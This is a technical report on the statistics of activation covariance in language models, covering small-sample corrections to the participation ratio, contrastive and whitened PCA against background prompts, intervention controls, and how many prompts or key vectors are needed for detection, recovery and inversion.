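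Centring complicates the formula because the sample mean depends on every prompt. Subtracting the mean creates terms that involve up to four prompts, and the correction keeps only those in which all the prompts are distinct, so it needs at least four vectors. Chun and colleagues rewrite these restricted sums as ordinary ones, which makes the computing time grow with n and d as it does for the naive ratio. Their method can also correct for sampled coordinates, but the version that corrects only for sampled inputs is the natural choice for a language model.

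The corrected numerator and denominator are each right on average, but their ratio can still have a small bias. In simulations with 50 underlying dimensions and added noise, the estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes and was slightly biased at the smallest.

The correction works well even at n = 64. For normally distributed noise of equal variance, the 2,016 distinct pairs of prompts typically give an estimate within about 3% of 4,096. The same prompts provide almost no information about the leading eigenvectors, because finding any one direction is far harder than estimating one average over all of them.

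The idea of using only distinct samples is older. *Spectrum Estimation from Samples* (2016) uses it to estimate sums of higher powers of the population eigenvalues, then recovers the spectrum from those sums. Higher powers help because very different spectra can have the same participation ratio. *Estimating the Spectral Moments of the Kernel Integral Operator* (2024) extends the 2016 method to data in which the coordinates are also a sample.

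### The Llama 3 experiment

Chun and colleagues tested the correction on a Llama 3 base model with 4,096-dimensional activations. They took 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese, Turkish and Greek, and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each sentence. They estimated the ratio for each language from random subsets of its sentences and averaged the results over languages.

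In the last layer, the naive ratio depended heavily on the number of sentences, while the corrected ratio stayed nearly constant. Correcting only for sampled coordinates was as bad as no correction, as expected when every coordinate is available. Nobody knows the true ratio for these activations, so the evidence for the corrected estimate is its stability and the simulations in which the true ratio was known.

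With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the naive ratio was far too low at every layer. It still rose towards the middle layers and fell again, as it should, but some finer variation was lost. Both results follow from the formula. At a fixed n, a larger true ratio always gives a larger naive ratio, but the differences shrink. With 48 sentences, true ratios of 50 and 100 would give naive ratios of about 24 and 32.

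Comparisons between layers or models can therefore be useful when n is the same. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight copies of a small language model that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. The early layers had participation ratios of 98 to 107 in the five copies that trained well, and 30 to 46 in the three that didn't. Comparing tasks with different numbers of prompts is riskier. A true ratio of 50 would be measured as 28 with 64 prompts, while a true ratio of 40 would be measured as 33 with 200 prompts.

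### An inert subspace from 200 prompts

A study of steering vectors shows how a rank count can mislead. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one such vector, because adding any direction that has no effect on the output gives another that works equally well. To estimate how many inert directions there are, they ran 200 prompts through two models, computed the activation covariance at three layers, and counted the singular values above 0.01. (They call this count the effective rank, a term this report reserves for a different quantity.)

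| Model | Dimensions (d) | Rank at the three layers | Reported inert fraction | (d − rank)/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,096 | 57, 59, 63 | 94.3%, 94.1%, 93.7% | 98.6%, 98.6%, 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2,048 | 139, 127, 116 | 86.1%, 87.3%, 88.4% | 93.2%, 93.8%, 94.3% |

The values in the last column follow the formula that Venkatesh and Kurapath state, but differ from the fractions they report. All six reported fractions equal 1 − rank/1000, as if both models had 1,000 dimensions. They are also impossibly low, because 200 prompts give at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues after centring. At least 95.1% of Llama's directions and 90.3% of Qwen's must therefore have zero sample variance.

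Correcting the arithmetic makes the inert fractions larger but no better as evidence, because pure noise that varied equally in all 4,096 directions would also leave at least 95.1% of them with zero sample variance. The ranks are somewhat informative, since they are well below 199. For equal-variance noise at this sample size, the largest nonzero eigenvalue is only about 2.5 times the smallest, so a cut-off at 1% of the largest would give a rank of 199. If that was the cut-off used, the activations do vary more in some directions than in others.

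The larger problem is that the argument needs directions in which changing the activations doesn't affect the output, while the covariance shows only the directions in which the activations differed across these prompts. A change along a direction that the prompts never varied may still strongly affect the output. When the paper's proof reuses the measured ranks, it assumes that the directions that varied are the ones that affect the output, although according to its limitations section, nobody has directly verified this match.

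The behavioural evidence doesn't depend on this count. For five traits, such as politeness and sentiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered each model with the original vector and with that vector plus a random perpendicular direction. Classifiers scored the outputs on 100 held-out prompts. With ten random directions per trait, the scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that the paper treats as negligible. This supports the narrower claim that clearly different vectors can have similar effects on a trait score.

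In a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the model's raw next-token scores by 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as steering did, so the added directions can't be assumed to be inert. The paper emphasises that this change was smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. If the size of the change depended only on distance, the ratio of the first change to the second would be about 0.71, because the replacement moves the activation √2 times as far. The ratios for Qwen were close to this, between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama were between 0.47 and 0.68, so its perpendicular directions had less effect than distance alone would predict, but they were still far from inert.

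### Variance and function

Even an exact participation ratio doesn't identify the directions a model uses or show whether the weak ones matter. In six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, Quemy restricted the final-layer activations to fewer dimensions and measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text). The participation ratios ranged from 1.2 to 113, but every model needed between 71% and 88% of its dimensions to stay within 5% of its original perplexity.

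In GPT-2 small, the final layer has a participation ratio of 1.4, and two directions account for 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along those two directions barely raised perplexity on a sample passage, while keeping only the top 32 components, which account for 99% of the variance, raised it from 29 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports a similar effect in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping even 256 components, with about 99.9% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 145.

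Quemy also moved GPT-2's final-layer activations a fixed distance along different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, in nats, a standard unit for the difference between two distributions. The average change was 0.12 nats for the eight directions of largest variance, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output.

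The mismatch may arise partly from how networks represent different features. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that networks can spread a nonlinear feature over many dimensions, so that it accounts for less variance than a simple linear feature does. A feature may therefore matter to the computation but contribute little to the participation ratio.

These perplexity results are for general text, and a narrow task may need far fewer dimensions. Quemy could predict GPT-2's next-token uncertainty from about half a dozen coordinates of the same activations, but needed hundreds to preserve the model's full set of predictions.

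## How can task variance be separated from variance common to all prompts?

Suppose a researcher runs 64 questions about capital cities through a model, and the leading component passes a held-out test. Another 64 questions from the same pool would then show the component again. But the questions also differ in length, wording and the country they name, and activations vary with these things on any task. New questions would differ in the same ways, so a test that uses only task prompts cannot show whether the component reflects the task or variation shared by all prompts.

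Separating task variance from common variance requires comparing the task covariance with a background covariance, computed from general text or from prompts for other tasks. *DPCA* (2017) notes that PCA generally can't reveal task-specific patterns, whether it is run on the task data alone or on the task and background data pooled together.

The choice of background text determines which variance counts as common. Questions about capitals vary more by country than general text does, so if the background is general text, a direction that encodes the country would look specific to the task. Questions about the same countries' currencies would be a better background, because they match the capital questions in topic, length and format and differ mainly in what they ask for.

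### Subtracting the background

The simplest comparison is a subtraction. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) looks for directions with large variance in the task data and small variance in the background, which are the leading eigenvectors of

$$S_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,S_{\text{bg}} .$$

The weight α sets the penalty for background variance. At α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA. According to *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021), when α is very large, the method amounts to PCA on the part of the task data in the background's null space, where the background has no variance.

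Adding a second direction to the running example shows the effect of α. Prompt length gives this direction a variance of 257 in both the task and the background, while the task direction has variance 17 in the task and 1 in the background. PCA ranks the length direction first. With unlimited data and α = 1, the length direction scores 0 and the task direction scores 16. With α = 0.5, the scores are 128.5 and 16.5, so the length direction still ranks first, as it does for any α below about 0.94.

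With limited data, subtraction produces both positive and negative eigenvalues from noise alone. Kumar and Charan (2020), in *Spectral statistics for the difference of two Wishart matrices*, derived the exact eigenvalue distribution for the weighted difference of two noise covariances with complex normal entries, and their formulas matched simulations of small matrices. They also treat the large-matrix limit, where the contributions of the two samples add. If g is again the average of 1/(λ − μ), now over the d eigenvalues μ of the difference, then outside the range of noise eigenvalues

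$$\lambda = \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma g} - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha y_2 g},$$

where y₂ = d/m for m background vectors. The upper edge is the smallest λ for g between 0 and 1/γ.

With 64 task prompts, 64 background prompts and α = 1, noise produces 63 eigenvalues between about 49 and 80 and another 63 between about −49 and −80. A researcher could easily mistake the first group for directions the task uses and the second for directions it suppresses. Increasing the background sample to 40,960 prompts shrinks the negative eigenvalues to between −0.5 and −1.7, but the positive ones still range from about 48 to 80 because they come from noise in the 64 task prompts.

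Strong shared directions cause a worse problem. Suppose the researcher knows the background covariance exactly, the length direction has variance 257 in both populations, and the task has no direction of its own. After subtraction with α = 1, the leading eigenvalue of the difference is still about 165, twice the noise edge. In a sample of 64, the length scores correlate by chance with the noise in the other 4,095 directions, and the resulting covariances are large because the scores are large. The background covariance has no matching terms to cancel them. The length direction accounts for 38% of the leading eigenvector's squared norm, and noise accounts for the rest. Doubling α lowers the eigenvalue only to 109.

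A reasonable null for subtraction must therefore include the shared directions, which the formula for equal-variance noise leaves out. Researchers can build one from fake tasks by setting aside part of the background, drawing 64 of those prompts at random for each fake task, and running the whole analysis as if they were the real task. If the real leading eigenvalue exceeds those from all of 19 fake tasks, the result is significant at roughly the 5% level. This method needs no formula and works for any α, provided that the prompts in the fake tasks are excluded from the background covariance.

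### Whitening by the background

The alternative is to divide by the background variance. The direction that maximises the ratio of task variance to background variance solves the generalised eigenvalue problem

$$S_{\text{task}}\,v = \lambda\,S_{\text{bg}}\,v ,$$

whose eigenvalues are those of S_bg⁻¹S_task. Equivalently, we can whiten the activations, which means multiplying each vector by S_bg^(−1/2) so that the background has variance 1 in every direction, and then run PCA on the whitened task vectors.

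Whitening removes the problem with the length direction because it rescales each activation vector before the covariance is computed. The standard deviation of the length scores falls from 16 to 1, and their chance correlations with the noise shrink too. If the background is known exactly, the whitened data follow the ordinary spiked model, so the noise edge is 81 and the task direction gives an eigenvalue of 85, as it did without the length direction.

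Subtraction and whitening can rank directions differently. Suppose one direction has variance 150 in the task and 100 in the background, and another has 2 and 0.1. Subtraction ranks the first direction higher, with a difference of 50 against 1.9, while whitening ranks the second higher, with a ratio of 20 against 1.5. Whitening can therefore give a high rank to a direction along which the activations vary very little.

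If the task adds variance along a direction u, the vector v that maximises the ratio of task variance to background variance is proportional to Σ_bg⁻¹u, where Σ_bg is the background covariance. This vector points in a different direction from u unless u is an eigenvector of Σ_bg. The vector v is the best one for computing a prompt's score, but deleting or steering along the task's extra variance requires u, which can be recovered up to scale by multiplying v by Σ_bg.

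In practice the background is an estimate too, and its errors enter through the inverse. Wachter (1980) found the resulting noise distribution for normally distributed data, and later work extended it to other distributions. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, give the modern form. With y₁ = d/n and y₂ = d/m < 1, the nonzero noise eigenvalues have density

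$$f(\lambda) = \frac{(1-y_2)\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\lambda\,(y_1+y_2\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \left(\frac{1\pm h}{1-y_2}\right)^2 ,$$

where h² = y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂. (This h is unrelated to the one in Silverstein's equation.) When d exceeds n, the remaining fraction 1 − 1/y₁ of the eigenvalues is zero. As m grows, y₂ goes to zero and the formula becomes the Marchenko–Pastur law.

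A task direction stands out only if its whitened variance ℓ, the ratio of its task variance to its background variance, exceeds (1 + h)/(1 − y₂), which is the square root of the upper edge. Its sample eigenvalue then approaches

$$\lambda = \frac{\ell\,(\ell-1+y_1)}{(1-y_2)\,\ell-1} .$$

The table applies these formulas to the running example.

| Background vectors (m) | Noise eigenvalues | Detection threshold | Eigenvalue for a spike of 17 |
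|---|---|---|---|
| Background known exactly | 49 to 81 | 9 | 85 |
| 40,960 | 54 to 91 | 9.6 | 95 |
| 8,192 | 88 to 180 | 13.4 | 181 |
| 4,500 | 310 to 1,590 | 39.9 | none outside the bulk |

For m = 40,960, y₂ is 0.1 and h² = 64 + 0.1 − 6.4 = 57.7, so the edge is (8.6/0.9)² = 91. Ten background vectors per dimension therefore put the edge only a little above 81, its value when the background covariance is known exactly. With two per dimension the edge is 180, and using 81 instead would count every nonzero noise eigenvalue as a task direction. The edge rises without limit as m falls towards d, because the background sample then has almost no variance in some directions by chance, and dividing by that small variance magnifies the task noise there.

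Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, studied detection when both signal-bearing and noise-only samples are scarce. One example is brain recording, where the period before a stimulus supplies the noise-only samples. They proved that if a signal's whitened variance is below a threshold, the leading eigenvalue converges to the same limit as for pure noise. With 320 dimensions, 160 signal-bearing vectors and 960 noise-only vectors, the threshold is 3.44, compared with 2.41 when the noise covariance is known. A signal with whitened variance 3 is therefore lost only because of errors in the estimated noise covariance. In simulations with the same dimension and number of noise-only vectors, detection was reliable above the predicted threshold, and the detection rate below it was close to the 1% false-positive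 rate.

The test compares the logarithm of each eigenvalue with a Tracy–Widom cut-off. For the running example, the 5% cut-off is about 91.8 with 40,960 background vectors, and the spike of 17 should produce an eigenvalue above it in most samples. With 8,192 vectors the cut-off is about 181, about equal to the spike's expected eigenvalue, so the test would miss the task direction about half the time.

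Nadakuditi and Silverstein require more background vectors than dimensions and leave the case with fewer as an open problem. In that case, a researcher can shrink the background covariance before inverting it, but Wachter's law then no longer gives the null distribution, which has to be estimated from fake tasks instead. The law also assumes that the background vectors are independent, and vectors from tokens in the same document are not.

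The sample of 64 prompts limits how accurately either method can recover the task direction. Even with a perfectly known background, the estimate from the whitened data is again 67 degrees from the true direction.

### Contrastive covariance subspaces

The steering method of Xenos and colleagues, published in October 2026, applies subtraction to language models. It starts with prompts for several concepts, such as the emotions anger, fear and surprise. For each concept c it computes the mean activation, and it measures everything from the average of these means. The scatter matrix of a concept is then

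$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top ,$$

where Σ_c is the covariance within the concept and δ_c is the displacement of its mean from the overall average. For a target concept t, the method takes the k leading eigenvectors of

$$S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}},$$

where S̄_other is the average scatter of the other concepts and r plays the role of α. It projects δ_t onto these k directions and adds the result, scaled to the chosen strength, to the model's activations as it writes.

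Xenos and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks, covering open-ended concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. The method scored higher than six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gains were on AxBench, the benchmark of open-ended concepts, where it scored 48 to 70% higher than the best other steering method. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked even better on AxBench.

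To test whether subtraction removes shared variance, the researchers planted a confound in ten AxBench concepts by choosing examples so that about 90% came from one topic. Without projection, the displacement's score fell by 46% and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.85. With projection, the score fell by 12% and the cosine was 0.07. This is good evidence that the method can remove a topic without topic labels. In another test, the score rose as the background grew to 20 other concepts, then declined at 50.

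Xenos and colleagues don't test whether the selected directions exceed sampling noise. They report no null distribution for the eigenvalues, and readers can't compute one from the paper because it doesn't state how many prompts were used per concept. They choose k and r by cross-validation on the quality of the steered text. That is a sensible way to tune a steering method, but a chosen k of 32 doesn't mean that a concept has 32 real directions. The chosen r ranges from 0 to 300, and for five of the 21 combinations of emotion and model it is 0, which switches the subtraction off.

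The displacement and the subspace are estimated from the same prompts, so they share some sampling noise. The projection may not remove it. The steering results don't depend on this, because the evaluation used other prompts.

*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired form of subtraction to make models pay more attention to marked parts of a prompt. It records the vectors that each attention head computes for a passage in three conditions: alone, with a relevant question, and with an irrelevant one. It subtracts the irrelevant condition from the relevant one for each passage, then computes how the differences vary with the passage's own vectors. One hundred synthetic pairs are enough to build the projections, and results from projections built on five different subsets of the data had a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.15%. The small sample matters less here because a head's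 vectors can be short, with 128 coordinates in Qwen3-4B. The method keeps enough directions to reach a set share of the squared singular values and, as in the work of Xenos and colleagues, doesn't use a noise test to choose the number.

Pairing each task prompt with a control of the same length solves the problem that left an eigenvalue of 165 in the length example. Subtracting one activation vector from the other removes the length score and its chance correlations, but it also adds noise. If the noise in the two vectors is independent, its variance doubles to 2, while the task direction has variance 16 + 2 = 18. The ratio is 9, exactly the detection threshold for 64 pairs, so a spike of 17 that was just visible before pairing would no longer be distinguishable from the bulk. Pairing therefore helps when the two prompts share most of their variation, but if they share little, it mainly adds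 noise.

### Does the model use the direction?

A direction can be real and specific to the task without affecting the model's answers. To find out, researchers intervene on it. Let the k columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let μ be a reference mean. For each activation vector x there are two standard interventions:

$$\text{ablate: } x \mapsto \mu + (I-UU^\top)(x-\mu), \qquad \text{retain: } x \mapsto \mu + UU^\top(x-\mu).$$

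Ablation removes the variation inside the subspace to test whether the model depends on it. Retention, also called projection, keeps that variation and removes the variation outside it, which tests whether the subspace is enough. In both cases the rest of the model runs normally on the altered activations. The prompts used to measure the effect should differ from those used to estimate U. Otherwise the subspace partly fits noise specific to those prompts, and ablating it affects them more than it would new prompts.

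Accuracy often falls after an ablation because the activations have become unusual. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review, recommends checking for this general disruption by repeating an intervention at the same magnitude in random directions. For an ablation, the random subspaces should match the real one in both rank and variance. If they match only in rank, the real ablation could have a larger effect just because it removes more variance. Deleting the length direction, which has a variance of 257, removes about 240 times as much variance as deleting a typical random direction.

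Rotating from a background eigenvector with more variance than the tested direction towards one with less, until the variance matches, gives a control direction. Different pairs of eigenvectors give different controls. The controls should match the tested direction's variance on held-out prompts, which is 3.4, not 85, for the estimated direction in the running example. If ablating the tested direction does more damage than ablating any of 19 such controls, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

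Other tasks provide a second control. If an ablation damages the target task but leaves similar tasks intact, general disruption is unlikely to be the cause. A negative result is harder to interpret with so few prompts, because ablating the estimated direction in the running example leaves 85% of the real direction's extra variance in place.

Another approach falls between choosing directions by variance and choosing them by intervention. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, combine each activation vector with a second vector that describes how the model's output responds to changes in the activation, then look for directions that are strong in both. One parameter sets the weight of the response, and when it is near zero the method reduces to PCA. They tested the method on image classifiers.

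### Learning the subspace from the model's behaviour

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) chooses the subspace entirely by its effect on the output. Its minimal viable subspace method fixes a layer and a rank k, applies retention at every token position, and adjusts U by gradient descent to bring the altered model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the original's. The method repeats this at several ranks and reports the smallest rank that preserves task performance.

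The task was to judge whether a one-step argument is valid, answering 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. The researchers generated 10,720 items and held out some wordings, some contents, and a version with invented words. Two directions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. The table gives accuracies averaged over the two models.

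| Test items | Original model | Subspace ablated | Only the subspace retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contents | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| New wordings | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Invented words | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

Ablation had almost no effect on scores for factual knowledge, working memory, arithmetic and a test of cognitive control, while retention reduced them to chance (0.50) or below. Both interventions lowered scores on a multi-step reasoning task.

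Kean and Boix-Adsera don't report using random subspaces as controls. The ablation left performance on other tasks intact, so general disruption is unlikely to explain its result. Comparing the learned directions with random subspaces of equal variance would still show how unusual those directions are.

The subspace's two directions may encode the model's answer rather than the reasoning that led to it. The answer is a single yes or no, so one direction is enough to carry it to the output once the model has computed it. In Qwen3-8B, a simple linear classifier could predict validity almost perfectly from layer 21 activations, just before the layer in question.

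In the last layer tested, the subspace had an even narrower role, controlling the choice between the characters "1" and "2". Ablating it there in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy on two-option factual questions to 0% when the options were labelled 1 and 2, but had no such effect when the labels were A and B. Someone who tested only one set of labels could have mistaken it for a subspace for logic.

The same study found that a coordinate's variance can differ greatly from how much the model uses it. From layer 6 of Qwen3-8B onwards, a single coordinate with massive activations holds 99.98% of the variance over all tokens, but the successful subspaces in late layers overlap with it no more than chance would predict. The coordinate does matter in early layers. At layer 6, the optimisation failed until the researchers forced two such coordinates into the retained subspace.

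The method doesn't solve the problem of small samples. Each fit used 1,600 steps of 16 prompts, or 25,600 prompt presentations, and required gradients through the model. The search also depended on the covariance for its starting point. It got stuck at most layers when it started from a random subspace of the full space, but succeeded when it started within the 2,048 leading principal components. Kean and Boix-Adsera haven't yet tested whether a few well-chosen components would work as well as the learned subspace.

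## How many task examples are enough?

The number of examples needed depends on what the covariance is for. In the running example, a researcher needs more than 16 prompts to detect the real direction, about 2,460 to recover it accurately, and about 41,000 to invert the covariance matrix without shrinkage.

### Detecting a direction

A spike stands out from the bulk if ℓ > 1 + √(d/n). Solving for n gives

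$$n > \frac{d}{(\ell-1)^2}.$$

For ℓ = 17 and d = 4096, the minimum is 4096/256 = 16 prompts. A direction that adds half as much variance needs four times as many.

The threshold comes from a theory of large samples, so it is rough at n = 16. Even if it held exactly, 17 prompts would be useless. The spike's eigenvalue exceeds the bulk edge by

$$\frac{(\ell-1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2}{\ell-1},$$

which is about 0.01 at n = 17, while the largest noise eigenvalue varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 3. Johnstone's 5% cut-off and Paul's normal approximation together give a rough detection rate. It is about half at 32 prompts, three quarters at 48, nine in ten at 64 and 99% at 96. For this spike, then, it is sensible to plan on four to six times the minimum. Weaker spikes need a smaller multiple because their minimum is already large. A spike of 5 has a minimum of 256, and 512 prompts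 would detect it about nine times in ten.

An uneven background raises the minimum. If the background variances are τ₁, …, τ_d, Silverstein's equation gives

$$n > \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\tau_j^2}{(\ell-\tau_j)^2},$$

provided that ℓ is larger than every τ. In the earlier example of an uneven background, 256 directions have variance 8.5 and 3,840 have variance 0.5. The spike of 17 then needs about 260 prompts instead of 16, although the average background variance is still 1. If some background directions have more variance than the task direction, no number of prompts will make the task direction the leading component.

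Whitening by a known background can lower or raise the minimum number of task examples. If the task direction replaces a direction with background variance 0.5, its whitened variance is 34 and the minimum falls from 260 to about 4. If it replaces a direction with background variance 8.5, its whitened variance is only 2 and the minimum rises to 4,096, because whitening amplifies the noise in all the low-variance directions.

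### Recovering a direction

Let c be the squared cosine that a researcher wants between the estimated direction and the real one. Solving the spiked-model formula for n gives

$$n = \frac{d\,\bigl(1+c(\ell-1)\bigr)}{(1-c)(\ell-1)^2}.$$

For ℓ = 17 and c = 0.9 (an angle of about 18 degrees), this is 4096 × 15.4/25.6, or about 2,460 prompts, more than 150 times the detection minimum. The table shows other cases with d = 4096.

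| True variance (ℓ) | Minimum for detection | Squared cosine of 0.5 | Squared cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 | 1,536 | 11,776 |
| 17 | 16 | 288 | 2,464 |
| 65 | 1 | 66 | 586 |
| 257 | below 1 | 16 | 145 |

The smallest entries are too small to take literally. They mean only that the detection threshold is no obstacle for a strong spike.

For strong spikes, the formula is close to c/(1 − c) times d/(ℓ − 1). Halving the added variance therefore roughly doubles the number of prompts needed for recovery, but quadruples the number needed for detection. Very high accuracy takes many prompts. For the spike of 17, raising the squared cosine from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about 27,000.

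How accurate the estimated direction must be depends on its use. In a deletion experiment, an estimate with a squared cosine of 0.9 leaves 10% of the direction's extra variance in place, while an estimate from 64 prompts leaves 85%. A researcher who only wants to rank the prompts in the sample along the real direction needs far fewer prompts than a squared cosine of 0.9 requires. The squared correlation between estimated and real scores is 1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)², which reaches 0.9 at 160 prompts.

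### A bound that doesn't depend on the dimension

The formulas so far require a spiked population. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, proved a result for normally distributed vectors with any covariance. It concerns the operator norm of S − Σ, which is the largest error in variance along any single direction. Relative to the largest eigenvalue of Σ, the expected error is of the order of

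$$\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}},\ \frac{r}{n}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\text{sum of the eigenvalues of }\Sigma}{\text{largest eigenvalue of }\Sigma}.$$

Here r is the effective rank. The theorem's definition differs slightly, but by no more than a constant factor. The hidden dimension d doesn't appear in the expression, so adding thousands of coordinates with almost no variance would hardly change the error. The expression is both an upper and a lower bound on the error, up to constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, so it shows how the error scales but can't give an exact sample size.

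In the running example, the eigenvalues of Σ add up to 4,112 and the largest is 17, so r is about 242. With 64 prompts, r/n is about 3.8, so the predicted error is roughly four times the largest eigenvalue. The spiked model gives a similar error. Its leading sample eigenvalue is 85, which overstates the true value by 68, or four times 17.

In the spiked model, the relative overstatement is d/(n(ℓ − 1)) and r/n is (d + ℓ − 1)/(nℓ). They match because both are close to d/(nℓ) when the spike is well above 1 but holds little of the total variance.

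The bound's r/n term, 17 × 3.8 or about 64, is the sample variance that each prompt's vector adds along its own direction. The √(r/n) term, 17 × 1.9 or about 33, comes from chance correlations between the prompts' scores on the real direction v and the noise in the other coordinates. Because of these correlations, multiplying v by S gives about 17v plus a noise vector of length √(17 × 4095/64), which is also about 33. Koltchinskii and Lounici use the same correlations to prove the lower bound.

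An older bound uses d in place of r. In the running example, it limits the error to 17 × 64 = 1,088, up to its own constant. The actual error along the estimated direction is about 82, since the sample variance there is 85 and the true variance is 3.4.

The theorem also limits how much the error varies from one sample to the next. In the running example, the typical variation is on the order of 17 × √3.8 × √(1/64), or about 4, which is small compared with the error. A second batch of 64 prompts would therefore give a leading eigenvalue near 85 again, so agreement between batches doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

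### When the variance falls off quickly

A small sample can be adequate when r is small, which happens when a few directions hold most of the variance. If the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α) over 4,096 directions, r depends only on α:

| Exponent (α) | Effective rank (r) | Relative error at n = 64 | n for a relative error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68 | 1.06 | 6,800 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 0.59 | 2,200 |
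| 1 | 9 | 0.37 | 890 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.20 | 260 |

The last two columns set the unknown constant to 1, so they are useful for comparing rows but not as exact requirements. The exponents that Liu, Paquette and Sous measured early in the training of language models, from about 0.6 to 1, cover the first three rows. (The table again extends their fitted curve to rank 1.)

An error of 0.37 is measured relative to the largest eigenvalue. At α = 1, the second eigenvalue is half the largest and the third is a third of it, so the error is bigger than the third eigenvalue. Sixty-four prompts might therefore give a fair estimate of the strongest direction or two, but the bound guarantees nothing about the rest. If these two directions reflect prompt length and format, we would learn little about the task from estimating them well.

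Massive activations make the problem extreme. In Qwen3-8B, Kean and Boix-Adsera found one coordinate that held 99.98% of the variance over all tokens, which puts r very close to 1. With 64 independent vectors, the bound gives a relative error of √(1/64), or about 12%. Because this is 12% of the giant coordinate's variance, it is about 600 times the total variance of all the other coordinates. The effective rank is a useful guide only after such coordinates are excluded.

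Small samples tend to mix directions of similar variance. Separating two such directions also requires the error to be small compared with the gap between their eigenvalues.

### Inverting the covariance

Inversion turns each eigenvalue λ into 1/λ, so the smallest eigenvalues affect the inverse most. For n vectors of d-dimensional noise with variance 1 in every direction, every true eigenvalue is 1. When n ≥ d, the smallest sample eigenvalue is about (1 − √γ)², where γ = d/n. This is 0 at n = d, 0.09 at n = 2d and 0.47 at n = 10d. The inverse is therefore too large in its worst direction by a factor of about 12 at n = 2d and about 2 at n = 10d.

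Most methods don't use the inverse by itself. They multiply some vector a by it, such as the difference in means between harmful and safe prompts. If Σ is the identity, the result should point along a. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives 1/(1 − γ) for the average of 1/λ and 1/(1 − γ)³ for the average of 1/λ². The squared cosine between S⁻¹a and a is the square of the first average divided by the second, which simplifies to

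$$1-\gamma = 1-\frac{d}{n}.$$

It is 0 at n = d, 0.5 at 2d and 0.9 at 10d. For any other invertible Σ, the same holds after whitening.

An experiment in knowledge editing tests these sample sizes on language models. Editing methods such as ROME, MEMIT and EMMET change a fact by altering weight matrices. Each fact has a key vector k, which is the input to the altered matrix. The methods compute a change that gives the new output for k and disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible. A single edit changes the output for another key x in proportion to kᵀC⁻¹x, where C is the uncentred covariance of key vectors from ordinary text. A poor estimate of C⁻¹ makes the edit spill over onto unrelated facts. By the averages above, the mean squared spillover is 1/(1 − d/n) times its minimum, so it is twice the minimum at n = 2d and only 11% above it at n = 10d.

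The original version of MEMIT computed C from about 44 million key vectors per layer, which took 36 hours on one GPU for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how far the number of key vectors could be reduced, and called the reduced versions the FastMEMIT family. Here, d is the length of a key vector, which is 6,400 for GPT2-XL even though its hidden dimension is 1,600.

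The editing score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the model preferred the new fact, how often it did so for a paraphrased question, and how often neighbouring facts stayed unchanged. The table gives results for 1,000 single edits with EMMET.

| Key vectors | GPT2-XL, overall | Llama 2 7B, overall | Llama 2 7B, neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 49.9 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| 2d | 82.6 | 74.4 | 49.5 |
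| 3d | 83.3 | 76.3 | 52.0 |
| 4d | 83.3 | 77.7 | 54.4 |
| 10d | 83.9 | 79.3 | 56.7 |
| 44 million | 83.6 | 80.8 | 59.0 |

With n = d vectors, all three component scores were close to 50 in both models, which is about chance level. With n = 2d vectors, GPT2-XL came within a point of its full score, but Llama 2 was still more than six points short. The new fact took hold in 99.8% of the Llama 2 edits and carried over to 99.0% of paraphrases. The whole shortfall was in neighbouring facts, where a poor estimate of the inverse covariance should cause errors.

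Dependence between tokens lowers the effective number of vectors, which probably explains part of the difference between the models. With MEMIT and small batches of edits, some Llama 2 matrices had no inverse when n was a low multiple of d. Gupta and colleagues took this as a sign that the cached vectors were highly correlated, and added a small regularisation term. As a general rule, they recommend 10d vectors, which is less than 0.4% of the original 44 million.

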